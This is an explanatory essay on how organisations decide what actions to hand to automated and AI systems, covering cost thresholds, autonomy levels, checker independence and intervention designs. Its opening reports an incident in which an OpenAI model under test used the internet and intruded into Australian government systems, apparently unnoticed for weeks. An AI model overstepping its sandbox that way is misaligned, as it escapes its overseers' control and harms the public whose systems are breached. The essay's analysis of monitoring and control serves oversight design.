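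Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish report based on the BBC's coverage, he said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said these changes let the company tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. At the same hearing, Anthropic's Dave Orr said his company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and found none.

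The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September, after OpenAI told it about the incident, and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the findings behind them. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which creates no duty yet and has no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government also plans a dedicated regulator that can impose significant penalties, and expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

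A reporting deadline could have shortened the four weeks or more between OpenAI recording the incident and emailing Services Australia, but not the weeks before that, when OpenAI had not noticed the incident. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the parliamentary committee examining AI wants independent auditors to have access to the companies' systems and a duty to tell the government about the risks and incidents they find. This might help with both delays. The auditors could start by trying to reach the internet from a test environment that the company believes is sealed.

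## A procedure for deciding what to hand over

Someone has to decide where a machine's limits should be before anyone can enforce them. The four conditions identify what to examine, but they don't specify how reliable the inputs must be or how quickly an action must be reversible. These requirements depend on each other. For example, an alarm that is right one time in ten may be reliable enough to justify disconnecting a laptop, but far too unreliable to justify disconnecting a hospital's records.

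### Starting with the operator

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their four functions, from information acquisition to action, as the start of a design method. The designer picks one function, picks a level of automation for it, and considers the effect on the people who will work with the machine. *Designing automation for human use* (2010) names four effects to look for: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If any of them looks unacceptable, the designer picks a different level. If they are all acceptable, the designer checks secondary criteria, including the machine's reliability, the consequences of its errors and how easily it fits with other systems. If the design fails on these, the designer again picks a different level.

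Suppose a hotel considers letting its sprinkler panel open the valves unless the duty manager objects within 30 seconds. That would reduce her workload, but she might stop checking the kitchen herself, and after a year she may be slower to tell burnt toast from a fire. The hotel could instead require her approval and estimate how much damage a fire would do while the panel waited for her.

Predicting the effect on operators is the hard part. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a complex workplace from experimental data, and the meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports little more than a general warning about breakdowns. Designers therefore have to test each option with the people who will do the job, including when the machine is wrong. The procedure also provides no way to weigh a lighter workload against a more serious error. *Designing automation for human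 use* itself calls for research that combines this kind of method with quantitative models.

### When waiting costs more than acting

A simple model compares two errors. A machine has raised an alarm and can act at once or wait for a person. The probability that the threat is real is p. C is the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L is the loss that acting at once would avoid if the threat is real.

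| | Threat is real | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | C |
| Wait for a person | L | 0 |

On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C and waiting costs p × L. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

L is easy to overestimate because it covers only the extra damage that waiting allows, not all the damage an attacker might do. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines a more general version, the expected cost of delayed action, as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. An organisation that cuts its analysts' response time from three hours to five minutes therefore reduces L and raises the threshold.

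If nothing is lost by waiting, the threshold is 100%. The Australian government would have lost very little by waiting for payslips before raising a debt from several years earlier, so even a calculation much more accurate than Robodebt's would hardly have justified skipping that step.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual allocation order. The threshold is 1/(1 + β), where β is the ratio of the two costs. The seven ratios listed in the paper, from 0.1 to 9, give thresholds from 91% down to 10%. Trying a range is useful because people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about the costs.

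### The same alarm on two computers

In a hypothetical example, a company's detector monitors a million events, of which 1,000 are attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless events, producing 990 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of the alarms are real because attacks are rare (they have a low *base rate*).

| | Office computer | Central server |
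|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating it by mistake (C) | $400 | $200,000 |
| Loss avoided by acting at once (L) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Threshold | 2% | 91% |
| Average cost of acting on an alarm | $364 | $182,000 |
| Average cost of waiting | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Cheaper choice | Isolate at once | Ask a person |

The machine will isolate ten office computers by mistake for every one that is under attack, and the company will still come out ahead.

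That result depends on the base rate as much as on the detector. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, fewer than 1% of alarms are real, and the machine should wait even before isolating an office computer. The break-even point is about one attack in 5,000 events, so a company can't safely copy its settings from a network that faces more attacks. An attacker can also lower the share of real alarms to 1.6% by adding 50,000 fake ones. Under the rule, the machine would then wait for analysts who have 61,000 alarms to read.

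Faster reversal lowers C. Suppose the server's $200,000 represents four hours of lost business at $50,000 an hour.

| Time until the server is back | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $200,000 | 91% |
| 30 minutes | $25,000 | 56% |
| 6 minutes | $5,000 | 20% |
| 2 minutes | $1,700 | 8% |

Only the two-minute restoration brings the threshold below 9%. Restoration time is counted from when the machine acts, so a one-click restore helps little if nobody discovers the mistake for an hour. Faster restoration also doesn't reduce some losses. If disconnecting the server always ruins $10,000 of half-finished orders, even an instant restoration can't bring the threshold below 33%.

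### When the person can be wrong too

The formula assumes that the person decides correctly after the delay. The expected-value analysis in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) instead uses the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the machine, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how often real failures occur. C/(C + L) simplifies that approach.

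Human errors lower the threshold. Suppose an analyst approves 20% of false isolations and dismisses 10% of real attacks, and each dismissed attack on the server costs a further $500,000. Waiting then avoids only 80% of the cost of a false isolation, or $160,000. When the attack is real, waiting costs an average of $70,000 instead of $20,000. The threshold becomes 160,000 / (160,000 + 70,000), or about 70%. That is still far above 9%, so even an analyst this unreliable is a better choice than automatic isolation.

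The formula also assumes that the person's time costs nothing. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) shows that when a review has a cost, the best rule has three zones. The machine dismisses improbable cases, acts on probable ones and sends those in between to a person. If reviews cost too much, the middle zone disappears. For the office computer, suppose a review costs $50 and an attack that nobody ever answers does a further $80,000 of damage. People should then review only cases where the probability of an attack is between about 0.06% and 1.7%.

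All of this depends on p, which the machine may estimate badly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models, none of them a current flagship, to predict human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then to act on the prediction or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation. The confidence level above which a model usually acted also varied widely. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

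Telling one model that an error was four times as bad as asking a person barely helped. It made the better choice in 64% of cases, compared with 62% before. After training to do the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, but only when the researchers supplied the probability of an error. When it had to make up that probability itself, its score fell to about 84%. Training can teach a model the arithmetic, but the probability should come from counting how often the machine has been wrong in similar cases.

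An organisation may not know the costs either. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has models first check whether either cost is missing. In its worked example, an event has a 30% chance, a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 80, so acting costs 14 on average and holding back costs 24. The two options can't be compared without both costs. Many companies probably can't make this comparison, because nobody has worked out what an hour without the payroll server would cost.

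### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem proposes a method that needs less arithmetic, for people who use AI to write, defend and test software. He rates each action on five criteria:

- *Consequence* is how much harm a wrong action would do.
- *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo it, and how quickly.
- *Time-criticality* compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review.
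- *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the machine can check its work.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker can shape the inputs, or whether the action changes the model or its safeguards.

He considers reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". The ratings set the highest level of autonomy an action may have. At L0, which is below the levels in the table, a person does the work.

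| Level | Arrangement | When Ghanem allows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Machine acts; people learn afterwards or never | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, an independent check and little exposure | Ranking security alerts |
| L3 | Machine acts within an envelope; a person can veto, and audits a sample | Too little time for review, with easy reversal or a good check; or only one L4 condition missing | Blocking an address, with automatic expiry |
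| L2 | Machine acts after approval | Serious or hard to reverse, with time for review | Merging code that controls logins |
| L1 | Machine advises | No good check, and serious consequences or high exposure | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |

The action envelope at L3 may include only actions that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. Any other action needs approval first, and if there is no time to get it, the machine may not act. This rule would exclude airbags, but Ghanem limits his framework to software and accepts that physical systems need separate treatment.

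At every level, he reserves some choices for people: changing the requirements or the envelope, accepting the remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, and signing off an incident. He does so because a checker can establish whether a program meets its requirements but not whether they are the right ones, and because current rules hold people accountable, not software. He does not base this on people having better judgment.

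Ghanem reports no experiment, and he leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low". Under his rule, a fast, reversible action with serious consequences and no good check meets the conditions for both L3 and L1, and he doesn't say which level should take priority.

One of his untested hypotheses is that when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more errors than approving each one. Anthropic's test supports only the part about approval, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up. But an auditor who reads 5% of actions will find only about 5% of one-off errors, which is no better than the testers did after many prompts. Sampling works much better for recurring errors. If a mistake affects 2% of actions, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one instance.

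### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A check adds little if the checker fails in the same cases as the machine. In the server example, suppose the company adds a second detector as accurate as the first. If their errors are independent, an alarm from both is about 91% likely to be real, which is almost exactly the server's original threshold. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, that probability is only 16%.

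Ghanem's covariance formula for faulty software also applies to any machine and its checker. Suppose the machine's error rate and the checker's miss rate both average 10%. If the two rates are unrelated, errors get through in 1% of cases. Now suppose both rates are 40% in a fifth of the cases, which are hard, and 2.5% in the rest. The covariance adds 2.25 percentage points, so errors get through in 3.25% of cases. The checker still misses 10% of errors on average across all cases, but it catches only about two-thirds of the errors this machine makes. A cruder checker that missed a quarter of the errors in hard and easy cases alike would let errors through in only 2.5% of cases.

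Ghanem suggests testing a checker before relying on it. A tester plants errors from a source other than the machine, measures how often the checker misses them, and compares that rate with its miss rate on the machine's own errors. In the example, the miss rate on the machine's own errors is 3.25 times the rate on planted errors. The tester has to repeat the measurement whenever the machine's model or the checker's model changes.

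Buying the checker from a different company isn't enough to make its errors independent, because companies train their models on overlapping data. Ghanem cites a preprint in which researchers combined five AI-written programs by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given. Rule-based software doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it finds only the faults its programmers anticipated. People can also lose their independence if they read the machine's verdict first, so Ghanem would have them record their own judgement beforehand. The experiment with veterinary radiologists suggests that this makes people disagree with the machine more often without making them better at spotting its errors.

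### Letting autonomy follow the record

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) considers the machine's record on the particular task, which Ghanem's criteria leave out. Its Human–AI Integration Framework is for teams that use AI for office work such as code and reports. A team rates each task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done that kind of task before. A matrix then assigns the task a tier. The table below shows some of the matrix's rows.

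| Task and record | Low consequence | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| The same, with an established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Medium on both, with an emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

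At tier 1 the AI assists a person. At tier 2 it produces the work and a person reviews all of it. At tier 3 it produces the work and a person checks a sample afterwards. At tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. Every piece of AI work has a named human owner.

A task needs at least three cycles without a critical error to reach tier 2, five more to reach tier 3 and eight more to reach tier 4. A single critical error demotes it immediately, and any team member can demote it without permission. Insulin pumps also gained new functions one at a time, after trials had supported each one. Bara also has people regularly do delegated work without AI, so that they stay able to check it.

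Bara has not tested the framework in a real team and describes its thresholds as informed estimates. Counting cycles seems a mistake, because a cycle may contain one piece of work or 50. A team should instead count the pieces it has checked. Eight faultless pieces are compatible with an error rate as high as 31%, while 400 put the rate below about 0.7%.

### Intervening without stopping the machine

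These methods mostly treat human control as approving an action, vetoing it or halting the machine. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes milder ways to intervene, with a self-parking car as the example. The driver can pause the car while small children walk past, steer briefly to keep the wheels off the soil around a tree, or tell the car to keep further from obstacles this time. Users can also change a setting to see what happens, schedule a change for a later period, or adjust several connected machines at once.

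The same options exist for decisions about individual cases. Suppose software warns that a factory pump is about to fail. The operator can reject the warning, raise the acceptable limit for pressure changes, or check whether a higher limit would still have caught earlier failures. If she has a spare pump ready, she can also ignore the warning to find out whether it was right.

In Herrmann's account, the machine takes over again after every intervention, so nobody can forget to switch it back on. He also argues that people who have to intervene routinely need a different machine or different settings. These interventions avoid a drawback of a full stop, which hands the whole job back to people at once. For example, the Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS and then had to move the stabiliser by hand. But people need time to understand each option, so a machine that can do serious harm in seconds still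 needs a plain stop control.

### Where the methods disagree

If the central server has a tested restoration that takes six minutes and an alarm is 9% likely to be real, the machine should wait under the formula, because the threshold is 20%. Ghanem would allow it to isolate the server within an envelope, because he permits L3 for isolating live machines when someone has tested automatic restoration. Bara's matrix never goes above tier 2 when the consequences are high, so a person would review the decision first.

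The formula gives the best answer here if its figures are roughly right. Ghanem's rule leaves out the probability that this particular alarm is real, but the owner of an envelope can easily add a minimum, such as 20%. Bara's matrix does not account for the consequences of delay. Here the window is two minutes and a review takes ten, so requiring approval rules out acting in time.

Herrmann would let users change a threshold for the case in front of them, while Ghanem reserves changes to an envelope for its accountable owner. Citigroup's traders kept changing a size limit without approval, which is a good argument for Ghanem's position. A reasonable compromise would let users tighten a limit for an hour but require the owner's approval to loosen it.

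Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, question whether to assess individual actions. Their method, from a research laboratory at the bank Santander, scores whole jobs. Automating a job must first offer a net benefit of at least 15%. The job must then score below 0.70 on each of four risks: lost know-how, weaker resilience, regulatory trouble and damaged trust. A weighted average of 0.60 or more also means a person must supervise. The weights come from discussion within the laboratory, and the worked examples are stylised.

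Their concern is still serious, because a company could automate 20 harmless tasks one by one and find that nobody remembers how to do the job without the machines. The method raises a warning when automation covers at least 80% of the time a process takes, but a single human step required by regulators cancels the warning. This exception is too generous, because a clerk who approves everything would satisfy it without preserving any know-how.

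### A working order

The methods fit together if each handles the part of the decision it is suited to.

1. Write down one action on one kind of target, such as isolating an office computer. "Responding to attacks" is too broad to assess.
2. Check whether accurate inputs would prove what the machine concludes from them. Compare its conclusions with a few hundred cases where someone has established the truth. If the method itself is wrong, as averaging was in Robodebt, stop here.
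3. Run the machine without letting it act, and record what it would have done. If 9% of 500 recorded alarms turn out to be real, the true rate is probably between 6.5% and 11.5%, which is precise enough to decide about both computers in the example.
4. Estimate C by timing a real restoration, and L by timing how long people take to respond. Calculate the threshold for low, middling and high values of each. If the answer changes within that range, leave the decision with a person until better figures are available.
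5. Try the arrangement with the people who will use it, and include some wrong answers without warning. If they rarely catch them, don't count their approval as a safeguard.
6. Put the limits in separate software. They should cover the permitted targets, the minimum probability, the number of actions an hour and the time after which each action expires. Name the person who may change them.
7. Practise stopping the machine and undoing its actions, at night as well as during the day. Compare the time this takes with how quickly the machine can do serious harm.
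8. Widen the limits only after a counted number of checked actions, and narrow them after one serious error. Repeat the third step whenever the model, the threat or the cost of a mistake changes.
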